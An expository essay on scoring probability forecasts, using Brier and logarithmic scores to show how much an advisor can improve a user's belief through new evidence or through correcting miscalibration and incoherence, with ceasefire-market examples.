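# How much can an advisor improve beliefs about uncertain events?

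## What does it mean to improve a belief about an uncertain event?

People who are unsure whether something will happen often ask for advice. The advisor may be a friend, a panel of experts, a crowd, a betting market or an AI system, and the advice may be just a probability or a set of reasons. An advisor may know something about the event that the person asking (the user) does not, or may handle the same evidence better and point out that the user has forgotten a statistic or is overconfident. Correcting such mistakes can help only until the user has made the best possible use of the evidence. The remaining uncertainty is about the event itself, and only new evidence reduces it. The tools for measuring this limit originated in efforts to grade weather forecasts fairly.

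On 17 November 2026 traders on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, put the chance of a 14-day pause in US strikes on Iran by 31 December at 69.5%, as Petrov reported in *Iran Ceasefire Odds Fall to 69.5%* (2026). The figure had dropped 11 points in a day. Imagine a user who gives the pause 80% and asks an advisor, who answers 70%. Whether that answer is a correction depends on what the user had already seen. A day earlier, 80% would have matched the traders almost exactly. If some piece of news then moved the price and the user missed it, the advisor is passing on evidence. If the user read the same news and failed to adjust, the advisor is correcting a mistake. For the arithmetic that follows, suppose that the two have read the same things and that 70% is the right conclusion to draw from them. (A market price is only a stand-in for that conclusion, since traders make mistakes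 too.)

### Scoring a stated probability

To grade a belief about an event, we need a numerical probability and an exact definition of the event. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter recalls that in 1961 President Kennedy's military advisors gave the planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, but the report that reached Kennedy called this "a fair chance". *Ukraine Peace Talk Odds Pass 80%* (Lopez, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Polymarket traders gave Russia–Ukraine peace talks by the end of the year an 81.5% chance, but a ceasefire only 13.5%. Two people could therefore give odds of "peace" that differ by 68 points without disagreeing, if one meant talks and the other meant a ceasefire.

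Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the best-known way of grading such numbers. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system": they studied how a forecast would affect their marks when they should have been studying the weather. His remedy was to take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and to square it. A user who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the pause comes about and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Brier added up the squared gaps for the event and for its opposite, so figures on his original scale are twice as large.)

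Squaring the gap removes the temptation to misreport that bothered Brier. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 80% gives 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22, stating 60% also gives 0.22, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by stating 70%. If the score were the plain gap instead, stating 70% would give an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while claiming certainty would still give 0.30, so the forecaster would do best by pretending to be sure.

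A scoring rule is proper if no other answer has a better expected score than a person's real belief, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper and the idea to at least 1952. The Brier score is strictly proper, while the plain gap between forecast and outcome is not proper.

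The logarithmic score is the other standard choice, and it too is strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the user's 80% scores 0.22 if the pause happens and 1.61 if it does not. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.611 from reporting 70% and 0.639 from reporting 80%, so the honest report again has the better expected score. The two scores differ most for extreme forecasts. A forecaster who declares an event certain and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite logarithmic score, which no later success can offset. Most of what follows uses the Brier score because its arithmetic is simpler.

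### Correctable error and the floor

Let p be the best available probability, the one that follows from using a given body of evidence perfectly, and let q be the probability that the user states. The event happens with probability p, and the user then scores (1 − q)². It fails to happen with probability 1 − p, and the user then scores q². So

expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p.

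Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

expected Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Over many events, the expected score is the average of (q − p)² plus the average of p(1 − p). The first term measures how far the user's probability, q, is from p, the probability that makes the best use of the evidence. An advisor can reduce this term, in principle to zero, without knowing anything new. The second term is the lowest expected score the user can reach with that evidence. It doesn't depend on q, so better reasoning can't change it.

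Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, derives the same result for medical forecasts (with p and q swapped) and points out that the penalty for an error depends only on its size. A forecast that is 10 percentage points off adds 0.01 to the expected score whether the event is a toss-up or nearly certain. The floor, however, varies a great deal with the event's probability.

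| Best available probability | Floor | Expected score when 10 points off | Expected score when 30 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0575 | 0.1375 |

The user's ceasefire question is in the middle row. Perfect advice would lower the expected score from 0.22 to 0.21, an improvement of less than 5%. Most people would think the correction worth having, but the improvement is small because nearly all of the 0.22 comes from not knowing what Washington and Tehran will do. Errors make up a larger share of the expected score when an event is close to certain. For an event with a 95% chance, a 10-point error accounts for about a sixth of the expected score and a 30-point error for about two thirds, because an error three times as large adds nine times as much to the score. How much an advisor can do by correction alone therefore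 depends on how large people's errors are and how close the best available probabilities are to 0 or 1.

If y is the outcome, the user's gap, q − y, is the sum of q − p and p − y. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, 2(q − p)(p − y), which must average zero for the split to hold. It does as long as q depends only on the evidence behind p, plus any random noise unrelated to the outcome. Given that evidence, p is right on average, so q is uncorrelated with p − y. A user with inside knowledge would break this condition. That user's q would rise above p mostly when the event was going to happen, so the cross term would be negative on average and the score could drop below p(1 − p).

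Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that the split holds under this condition for every proper scoring rule, not only those that square the error. For the logarithmic score, the floor is the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and the correctable part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the ceasefire case, the floor is 0.611 and the user's extra ten points add 0.028, so correction could again remove less than 5% of the total.

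### Uncertainty relative to evidence

Brier's paper lists ten real forecasts of rain, and rain fell on three of the ten occasions. On the scale used here, a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, which is 0.3 × 0.7. That is the floor for someone who knows only the base rate, meaning how often it rains. A forecaster who said 20% every time would have scored 0.22, and the extra 0.01 is the square of the 10-point error. The actual forecasts scored 0.095. Luck may have played a part, with only ten cases, but the meteorologists could get below 0.21 without it because they had also looked at the weather.

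So the floor depends on the evidence available, and richer evidence has a lower floor. The following example adapts one from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado to ceasefires, with some invented details. Suppose that in half of all negotiations the two sides have secretly settled the main issue, and a ceasefire then follows 90% of the time. In the other half they have not, and a ceasefire follows 10% of the time. A user who cannot tell which half a case belongs to can do no better than say 50%, which gives a floor of 0.25. An advisor who can tell will say 90% or 10%, which gives a floor of 0.09. The difference of 0.16 comes from the advisor's extra information. Criticizing the user's reasoning could not close any of this gap, because 50% was the correct answer given the user's evidence.

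An advisor in this position has an informational edge, meaning evidence about the event that the user lacks. How much that evidence helps depends on what the user already knows. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, use the example of a commuter wondering about rain. A barometer reading is less useful to a commuter who has already seen the clouds. The dew point and the temperature may each be of little use alone but much more useful together, since rain is likely when they are close. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give a general rule. Under a strictly proper score, someone who uses extra evidence correctly never does worse in expectation, and does strictly better unless the evidence never changes the forecast. This holds only on average. A well-calibrated advisor who says 90% will be badly wrong one time in ten, with a squared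 error of 0.81, against 0.25 for an ignorant user who says 50%.

A real advantage over other traders can be very large. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with betting on the removal of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, while helping to plan the raid that captured him. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, he staked about $33,000 on Polymarket and made about $410,000. These are allegations, and ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) reported that prosecutors were still opposing a motion to dismiss the case in August. If the figures are right, he paid between seven and eight cents for every dollar he got back, so other traders were treating these events as very unlikely. Their reasoning may have been sound, but they didn't know about the plan.

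New public evidence can also change a probability. At the start of November 2026, the probability that a US–Iran ceasefire would hold through 2 November fell in a day from 98% to 78% after US strikes on Qeshm Island (Petrov, 2026, *Iran Ceasefire Odds Fall 20 Points to 78%*). The earlier 98% may still have been the best available probability given the previous day's evidence.

How much an advisor can help depends on how much of the user's uncertainty is ignorance that someone else could remove. Spiegelhalter demonstrates this by holding up a coin and asking an audience for the probability of heads. People say 50%. He flips the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks again, and people hesitate before repeating 50%. Their answer and their floor of 0.25 are the same both times, but nobody in the room could have helped them before the flip, and now Spiegelhalter can. The uncertainty before the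 flip is usually called aleatory, and the uncertainty after it epistemic. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines uncertainty as epistemic if the person modelling the problem sees a possibility of reducing it through more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. By this definition, aleatory uncertainty can become epistemic when someone finds a new source of data.

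Machine learning writers often use the same labels for the two parts of the expected score. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), for instance, relates the floor to aleatoric uncertainty and the excess to the learner's imperfect knowledge. These labels can mislead a user seeking advice, because a good deal of the user's floor may come from not knowing things that other people already know.

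An event is genuinely uncertain, relative to a body of evidence, when perfect use of that evidence still leaves its probability well away from 0 and 1. When an advisor is involved, that evidence includes everything either the user or the advisor has. The covered coin is not genuinely uncertain if the advisor has peeked at it. The pause in strikes is genuinely uncertain if both have only the newspapers, even if a general in one of the capitals knows what is about to happen. The claim that "nobody could know" is stronger, because it means that no evidence obtainable at the time would have moved the probability much nearer to 0 or 1. It is also far harder to establish, so estimates of how much uncertainty is unavoidable in practice are disputed.

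In the split, p stands for the probability that a body of evidence supports, so it doesn't depend on there being a true probability. This is much like the working definition that Spiegelhalter quotes from Alan Turing, who took a probability to be how often we should expect an event to happen, given the evidence we have. Spiegelhalter would object to talk of a right probability, because he argues that outside a few settings such as dice, roulette wheels and genetic inheritance, probabilities are judgements with no true value behind them. His objection does weaken any claim to know p for a particular political event. Deciding which past cases resemble a pause in strikes on Iran takes judgement, and two careful people could arrive at 65% and 75% without either having made an identifiable mistake.

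### Why one outcome cannot show whether a forecast was good

Suppose the pause happens. The user who said 80% scores 0.04 and the advisor who said 70% scores 0.09, so the advice looks like a mistake. If 70% was the best available probability, the pause will happen seven times in ten, so the worse forecast will usually get the better score. A forecast of 100% would get a perfect score of 0 in those same seven cases. In the other three, the advisor scores 0.49 and the user scores 0.64. The advisor's average advantage is therefore 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is exactly the correctable error.

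Averaging scores over many events reduces the effect of chance, but slowly. Hoessly simulated sets of 300 cases with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts that matched those probabilities exactly had a median score of 0.167, and 95% of the scores fell between 0.144 and 0.19. Hoessly then gave the forecasts random errors of up to 20 percentage points in either direction. The median rose only to 0.179, and the new range of 0.156 to 0.203 overlapped heavily with the first.

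A low average score can also come from easy questions, so Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. A forecaster who says 85% about events that have a 95% chance of happening has an expected score of 0.0575 and makes a correctable error every time. One who says 70% about events that have a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.21, and an advisor could not improve on it without new evidence.

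## Can advice without new information improve a rational person's belief?

An advisor with no new evidence cannot improve the beliefs of a perfect reasoner, meaning someone who always states the best available probability given her evidence. The advisor can reread the same reports, write a summary, run a simulation or argue for an hour, but none of this will make her probability more accurate. The proof takes only a few lines. The assumptions deserve more attention, because real people constantly fail to meet one of them.

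### The zero-gain theorem

Let x be everything the user knows that bears on the event, and let p be the best available probability given x. The advisor has no other evidence about the event, so the advice can depend only on x and on chance. "Chance" here means anything unrelated to how the event turns out, such as a coin toss, the advisor's mood or the random numbers in a simulation.

Among all the cases in which the user has evidence x, the event happens in a fraction p. The advisor's coin or mood splits these cases into groups, one for each possible piece of advice. Since the split has nothing to do with the outcome, the event still happens in a fraction p of each group, so p is still the best available probability after the user hears the advice. Under a proper scoring rule, no other number has a better expected score than p, which she would have stated anyway. This is true for every piece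 of advice and every x, so no way of using the advice can improve her overall expected score.

Kong and Schoenebeck use the same group-by-group comparison to prove their rule about the value of extra evidence. Here the gain is zero because the advice never changes the best available probability.

Following advice that contains no new information can make a belief less accurate. Suppose that 70% is the best available probability and that the advisor tosses a coin to choose between saying 60% and 80%. A user who adopts the advice worsens her expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22. If she moves only halfway, to 65% or 75%, her expected score worsens to 0.2125.

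### Blackwell's ordering and Good's theorem

The zero-gain theorem is a special case of a result by the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one source of evidence is at least as useful as another in every decision problem. This holds exactly when the second source is a garbling of the first, which is Chen and Waggoner's term for a signal that someone could produce from another signal by adding randomness. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the theory to experiments with infinitely many possible results. Advice that depends only on x and chance is a garbling of x. The user could have produced it herself from x and the roll of a die, so having both x and the advice is no better than having x alone.

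Pruss (2025) connects this ordering to scoring rules. One experiment is at least as good as another under every proper scoring rule exactly when it meets a condition that goes back to Blackwell's 1953 paper. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. For example, an informant might reveal the outcome 60% of the time and otherwise admit to knowing nothing, while an analyst always gives a verdict and is right 90% of the time. For a user who starts at 50%, the informant lowers the expected Brier score to 0.10 and the analyst lowers it to 0.09. Under the logarithmic score the informant is better, with an expected loss of 0.28 against 0.33. The choice between two informative sources can therefore depend on the scoring rule, but advice without evidence doesn't help a perfect reasoner under any proper scoring rule.

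In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximizes expected value never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing, and expects to gain if the evidence could change the choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and much other evidence. Ayer asked why a bettor should use the second probability if both are correct relative to their evidence. Torsell finds that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published an argument closely related to Good's in 1931.

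*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example that shows why. Sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7. Without further evidence, the user stays in and gets 8. If she can first learn whether it is raining, she stays in for 8 when it is and goes out when it isn't, which is worth 10 on average. Her expected value rises to two thirds of 10 plus one third of 8, or about 9.3. She could still stay in or go out whatever she learned, so looking first removes none of her options. Good's proof generalizes this observation. The gain is only in expectation. On a windy day, she goes out after a true report that it isn't raining and gets 6, when she could have had 8 indoors.

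Stating a probability is also a choice, so the argument applies to scores as well. Pettigrew credits the philosopher Graham Oddie with the version for strictly proper scores, and resolves an apparent contradiction in it. Under such a score, the user expects her present probability to score better than any other she could state now, yet she expects to score better still after learning something. Both are true because her later probability will depend on what she learns, which she doesn't yet know. She also can't expect it to be higher or lower on average than her present one, because a perfect reasoner who expected an advisor to raise her probability on average would already have raised it.

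Good's theorem fails for a user who doesn't fully understand her own evidence. Pettigrew simplifies a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which someone glances at an unmarked clock. Suppose the hand can be at any of four positions and a glance rules out only the position opposite the true one. The user wants to know whether the hand is at an odd-numbered position, and starts at 50%. If the hand is at 1, the glance leaves her with 4, 1 and 2. Two of these are even, so she lowers "odd" to one third. Wherever the hand is, she ends up giving the true answer a probability of one third, and her Brier score rises from 0.25 to 0.44. A perfect reasoner would notice that she can rule out position 3 only when the hand is at 1, and would know exactly where the hand is. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for people with imprecise beliefs, such as "somewhere between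 60% and 80%", under the existing plausible decision theories for such beliefs.

### What an informational edge is worth

Suppose now that the advisor does have evidence that the user lacks. The user would have stated her old probability, q, and the evidence moves her to p, the best available probability given everything that both of them know. From the split in the previous section, her expected score would have been (q − p)² + p(1 − p) and is now p(1 − p). She has gained (q − p)², the square of the distance she moved. Averaged over everything the evidence might have shown,

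expected Brier gain = average squared movement of a perfect reasoner's belief.

Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) prove a general form of this in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*. The expected loss from using any forecast instead of the best-informed one equals the average squared difference between the two.

Suppose a user starts at 50% and sees a signal that is right 60% of the time, whether or not the event happens. The signal moves her to either 60% or 40%. Both are moves of 10 points, so the gain is 0.01.

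| How often the signal is right | Belief after hearing it | Expected Brier score | Share of the original 0.25 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0% |
| 55% | 55% or 45% | 0.2475 | 1% |
| 60% | 60% or 40% | 0.24 | 4% |
| 70% | 70% or 30% | 0.21 | 16% |
| 80% | 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 36% |
| 90% | 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 64% |
| 100% | 100% or 0% | 0 | 100% |

A source that is right 60% of the time about a toss-up provides real evidence, and a gambler could grow rich by using it on many even-money bets, but it reduces the Brier score by only 4%. It reduces the logarithmic score by about 3%, while a source that is right 70% of the time reduces it by about 12%. Weak signals also add up slowly. It takes five independent signals that are each right 60% of the time to improve the score more than one that is right 70% of the time.

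Beliefs about rare events are no easier to improve. If an event has a 5% chance, a signal that is right 70% of the time moves a perfect reasoner up to about 11% or down to about 2%. The expected score falls from 0.0475 to 0.0458, an improvement of 3.5%. Large gains come from evidence that changes beliefs a lot. The strikes on Qeshm Island lowered the price of the ceasefire from 98% to 78%. If both prices were the best available probabilities, a user who missed the news and stayed at 98% would have worsened their expected score by 0.04, four times as much as the 10-point error in the original example.

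### What disagreement reveals

In that example, the user said 80%, the advisor said 70%, and they had read the same things. This disagreement would be strange between two perfect reasoners. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior (the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence) and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

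The theorem holds even if the two have seen different evidence, because a perfect reasoner's probability carries information about what she has seen. Suppose both start at 50% and each privately gets an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. If the user's signal points to yes and the advisor's to no, they announce 70% and 30%. Each can then infer the other's signal, and since the signals cancel, both return to 50%. If both signals point to yes, both announce 70% and should then rise to 84%. But if both had seen a single shared signal, the matching announcements would add no information, and they should stay at 70%. A perfect reasoner's response to another person's probability therefore depends on what evidence she thinks it is based on.

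If a disagreement survives after each side has taken the other's number into account, at least one of Aumann's conditions has failed. The two may have different priors, one may not know or trust what the other thinks, or one may have reasoned badly. In the ceasefire example, either their priors differ or somebody has made a mistake, but the numbers alone don't show which is true or who made the mistake. No real user has grounds to be so certain of her own reasoning that she can dismiss the advisor's 70%. That number is evidence about the quality of her reasoning, even when it contains no evidence about Iran.

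An advisor's reasons can improve a belief far more than the advisor's probability can, even when both people are perfect reasoners. Econlib's article on Cowen and Hanson's "Are Disagreements Honest?" quotes the two economists as calling another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". It can be, as in the example with two signals, but people can also agree without having pooled what they know. Arieli and colleagues give a case that can be restated with coins. Two fair coins are flipped, two experts each see a different one, and the event happens if the coins differ. Each expert says 50%, so neither learns anything from the other, and their expected score stays at 0.25. If they had described their coins, they would have known the outcome and their expected score would have been zero.

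### People who cannot draw every conclusion

The zero-gain theorem assumes that the user has already worked out everything her evidence implies. Pettigrew retells an example from the philosopher Jane Friedman in which a woman stands outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. She overhears that Madison Avenue runs from north-east to south-west, and she noticed on a map months ago that Park Avenue runs parallel to it. She could conclude that Park Avenue runs the same way, but her attention is on the counting. If a companion drew the conclusion for her, she would learn something without getting any new evidence.

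Standard probability theory has trouble describing how advice without new information could improve a rational person's belief, because it requires such a person to be certain of every logical truth. Pettigrew builds on Ian Hacking's proposal, also from 1967, to drop this requirement. On this view, someone who has not proved a theorem may treat it as possibly false, and a proof rules out that possibility much as an observation would. Good came close to the same idea. Torsell reports that Good treated looking through one's own stored evidence as an observation, worth making if it takes almost no effort. Reasoning usually takes more effort than that, so people leave much of it undone, and an advisor can do some of it for them.

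*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to measure the value of advice that contains no new information. In classical information theory, processing data can never increase the information it carries about something else, a rule called the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues point out that this rule fits badly with the example of an intercepted message in code. Someone with unlimited computing power could break the code, so by the classical measure the coded message is as informative about the enemy's plans as the plain text, even though it is useless to anyone who can't break the code.

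Their measure begins with a set V of prediction methods that the user is able to carry out. Write H(Y | X) for the lowest expected logarithmic score that any method in V can reach when predicting Y from the data X, and H(Y) for the lowest it can reach without X. Then

usable information from X about Y = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, this equals the classical measure. For real users V is smaller, so processing can increase the usable information. Suppose a user starts at 50% and receives a cable, in a code she can't decode, that states whether the pause in strikes will happen. Her expected logarithmic score is 0.69 both before and after she receives it, so its usable information is zero. An advisor who decodes the cable for her lowers her score to 0 without adding any facts. Usable information is never negative on average, because V must allow the user to ignore the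 data. It can be negative in an individual case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, so accurate data can sometimes make a prediction worse.

Xu and colleagues describe this as violating the data processing inequality. The inequality still holds for classical information, and the zero-gain theorem still holds for a user who can carry out every method. Their work shows that classical information is the wrong measure of what a real person can get out of data.

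In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) divide data, as seen by an observer with limited computing time, into structure the observer can learn and what still looks random. Among the programs that can predict the data within that time, they pick the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected logarithmic score, both in bits. The program's length measures the learnable structure, which they call "epiplexity", and its expected score measures the apparent randomness, called time-bounded entropy. Time-bounded entropy is close to a floor on the expected score for someone with limited computing power. It usually falls as the available computing time grows, whereas the floor set by the evidence does not change.

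The two floors can be far apart. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits that looks random. Given enough of the string, a perfect reasoner could work out the seed and predict the rest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a secure generator, any observer with realistic limits on computing time faces nearly the full uncertainty of a truly random string. Whether the seed counts as new information therefore depends on how much the observer can compute. A perfect reasoner who has seen enough of the string would learn nothing from being told the seed, but any real user could then predict the rest far better.

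### From proofs to future events

Mathematics is the clearest case of advice that helps without new evidence. A user asked whether 8,051 is prime might check that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it and say 40%, since about two in five numbers of that size that pass those tests are prime. The best available probability is 0, because the answer follows from arithmetic she already knows. If an advisor tells her that 8,051 is 83 times 97, her Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0. For any mathematical question that a proof can settle, the best available probability is 0 or 1, so the floor is zero and the user's entire expected score is correctable. A proof also removes the need to trust the advisor. The user can check the factors with one multiplication, whereas if the advisor had said only "not prime", she would have had to judge how reliable the advisor was.

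The birthday problem is more clear-cut than most questions about the future. Suppose that 23 strangers are about to meet, and the user puts the chance that two of them share a birthday at 10%. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the correct figure is just under 51%. An advisor who calculates this, or simulates thousands of random groups, lowers her expected score from about 0.42 to 0.25, a 40% reduction. The advice draws only on what she already knew and, in the simulation, on random numbers, so it would not help a perfect reasoner. It cannot lower her expected score any further, because even with the correct probability the outcome is close to a toss-up and depends on who attends.

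Computation can remove all uncertainty about a future state if someone knows the present state and the rule by which it changes. Finzi and colleagues tested language models on rows of 64 cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models were trained to predict the row 48 steps ahead. Under one rule they soon predicted perfectly. Under another, called rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power. Under rule 30 they made no progress, as if the future row were random. Yet anyone who knows rule 30 can find the answer with 3,072 simple look-ups, which a laptop does in an instant. An advisor with a laptop could therefore eliminate the entire error of a forecaster who tried to guess the final row without working through the steps.

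A related experiment with rule 54 compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that could write out the rows in between. The direct models did better with little computing power, but above a certain threshold the step-by-step models suddenly overtook them, probably because they had learned to apply the rule repeatedly. Showing the user how to break up a problem may therefore help only if she has time to follow every step.

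Most events that people ask about don't come with a known rule and a fully visible starting point. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow until they make a detailed forecast useless. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer can still learn how often each kind of state occurs, which gives a good probability but doesn't settle the outcome. Political events are even harder to predict, because part of the starting point is in the minds of a few officials, some of whom may not have decided yet, and nobody has a rule for computing what they will do. Thinking longer about the newspapers can take the user from 80% to 70% if she has overlooked something in them, but it can't reveal a decision that they contain no evidence of.

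Markets fall somewhere in between. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) argues that a market's workings may be partly deterministic, so an investor with limited computing power faces a problem of discovery as well as chance. Its example is a simulator that can teach a risk model about crises without new market data, because the model could not have worked out the simulator's consequences by itself. This is a fair extension of the argument, but it covers only what follows from the simulator's assumptions. The investor still needs evidence from real crises to learn whether they resemble the simulated ones.

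## Which errors can an advisor correct without new information?

Suppose that when a user says she is 90% sure, her predictions come true only 70% of the time. Her average Brier score on those predictions is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. If an advisor persuades her to say 70% instead, her score improves to 0.21. The advisor can do this without knowing anything about the events. An advisor can also fix beliefs that contradict each other, get her to account for a base rate she has neglected, and reduce the error caused by noise, meaning variation in her forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

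### Miscalibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other number she uses. The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to isolate the cost of miscalibration in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Let s be the probability she states, f the frequency with which events happened when she stated that number, and b the base rate across all her events. Then

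average Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where reliability is the average of (s − f)², resolution is the average of (f − b)², and uncertainty is b(1 − b). Despite its name, a large reliability term is bad, because it measures how far her numbers are from the frequencies they should match. Resolution measures how well her numbers separate events that happen from events that don't.

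Suppose a forecaster assigns a 90% probability to 100 events, of which 70 happen, and 10% to another 100, of which 30 happen. The base rate is 50%, so uncertainty is 0.25. Reliability and resolution are both 0.04, so her Brier score is 0.25. Her ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones improves her score by 0.04, but her exaggerated probabilities worsen it by the same amount. If she changes 90% to 70% and 10% to 30%, the reliability term falls to zero and her score improves to 0.21.

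Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that replacing each stated probability s with its observed frequency f lowers the score by exactly the reliability term. Recalibration can do no more than that. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, compare forecasting to sorting days into bins and putting a label on each bin. Recalibration corrects the labels without changing the sorting. A forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one has sorted perfectly, so correct labels would take her score from 0.0625 to zero. Most people sort much less well, so their scores would stay above zero even with correct labels.

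The score after recalibration can still be above the floor set by the user's evidence. Of the events she called 90%, her evidence may have supported 95% for half and 45% for the other half. Changing them all to 70% gives a score of 0.21, above the floor of 0.1475. A rule that uses only her stated probability can't distinguish the two kinds of event, but an advisor who listened to her reasons might.

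Calibration is also easy to achieve without knowing much. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) points out that New York has about 121 days of rain or snow a year, so anyone who says 33% every day is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather, without understanding it. An advisor could make the user above calibrated by telling her to say 50% every time, but that would leave her score at 0.25 and discard what she knew, so the correction has to preserve the way she sorts events.

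### How much of a record recalibration needs

To know that events the user calls 90% likely happen 70% of the time, the advisor needs a record of her past forecasts and their outcomes. This record describes the user and adds no information about the next event beyond what her forecast already conveys.

Foster and Hart show that a very simple procedure works: whenever she says 90%, replace it with the frequency of the event on all earlier occasions when she said 90%. In the long run, this does as well as recalibrating with hindsight. If she uses K different numbers, the shortfall after t forecasts is at most

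K(ln t + 1)/t.

With eleven numbers (0%, 10% and so on up to 100%), the bound is 0.087 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.011 after 10,000. Few people ever make 10,000 forecasts, but the procedure does better on ordinary events than in the worst case the guarantee covers, where an adversary picks the outcomes to make it fail.

Suppose the events a user calls 90% happen independently and 70% of the time. Her overconfidence then adds 0.04 to her average squared error. If an advisor replaces her 90% with the frequency in n past cases, that frequency will miss 70% by a squared error that averages 0.21/n. With five cases this is 0.042, so the correction would make her forecasts slightly worse on average. With 20 cases it is about 0.01, so the correction achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement. Correcting smaller errors requires more past cases. Saying 80% instead of 70% adds only 0.01,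 so the advisor needs more than 21 past cases of "80%" before this kind of correction helps on average.

Fitting one smooth curve to all her forecasts makes better use of a short record than treating each number separately. Siegert mentions logistic regression as one way to do this, and warns that separate frequencies are unreliable when a forecaster uses nearly as many different numbers as she makes forecasts. If she uses each number only once, every f is 0 or 1, and recalibration appears to give her a perfect score. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the usual calculation overestimates what recalibration could achieve.

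In Goel and colleagues' data on American football, an apparently correctable error may have been due to chance. In each of 15 weeks in 2008, they paid 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to estimate the chances of the teams playing that weekend, and averaged the answers of those who felt confident. The averages had a calibration error of 0.10, which adds 0.01 to the Brier score. Removing it would apparently have improved the poll's score from 0.22 to 0.21, the same as the Las Vegas betting market's. But the poll covered at most 240 games. If the averages fell into ten groups, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would show an error of about that size by chance. Recalibration might therefore have brought the poll level with the market or not improved it at all.

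Some forecasters leave little to correct. Siegert took 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures and subtracted a constant warm error of 0.64 degrees. The corrected forecasts scored 0.138 on a version of the Brier score for quantities, where lower is better, compared with 0.22 for using the historical record alone. Recalibration improved their score only to 0.136.

### Incoherence

An advisor can see some errors without any record. Suppose a user gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and, when asked separately, gives a dry day 50%. The two should add up to 100%, so her beliefs are incoherent, meaning they break the rules of probability. Taking ten percentage points off each leaves 60% and 40%. This lowers her penalty, the sum of the two Brier scores, by 0.02 whether or not it rains.

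| Rain | No rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.98 |

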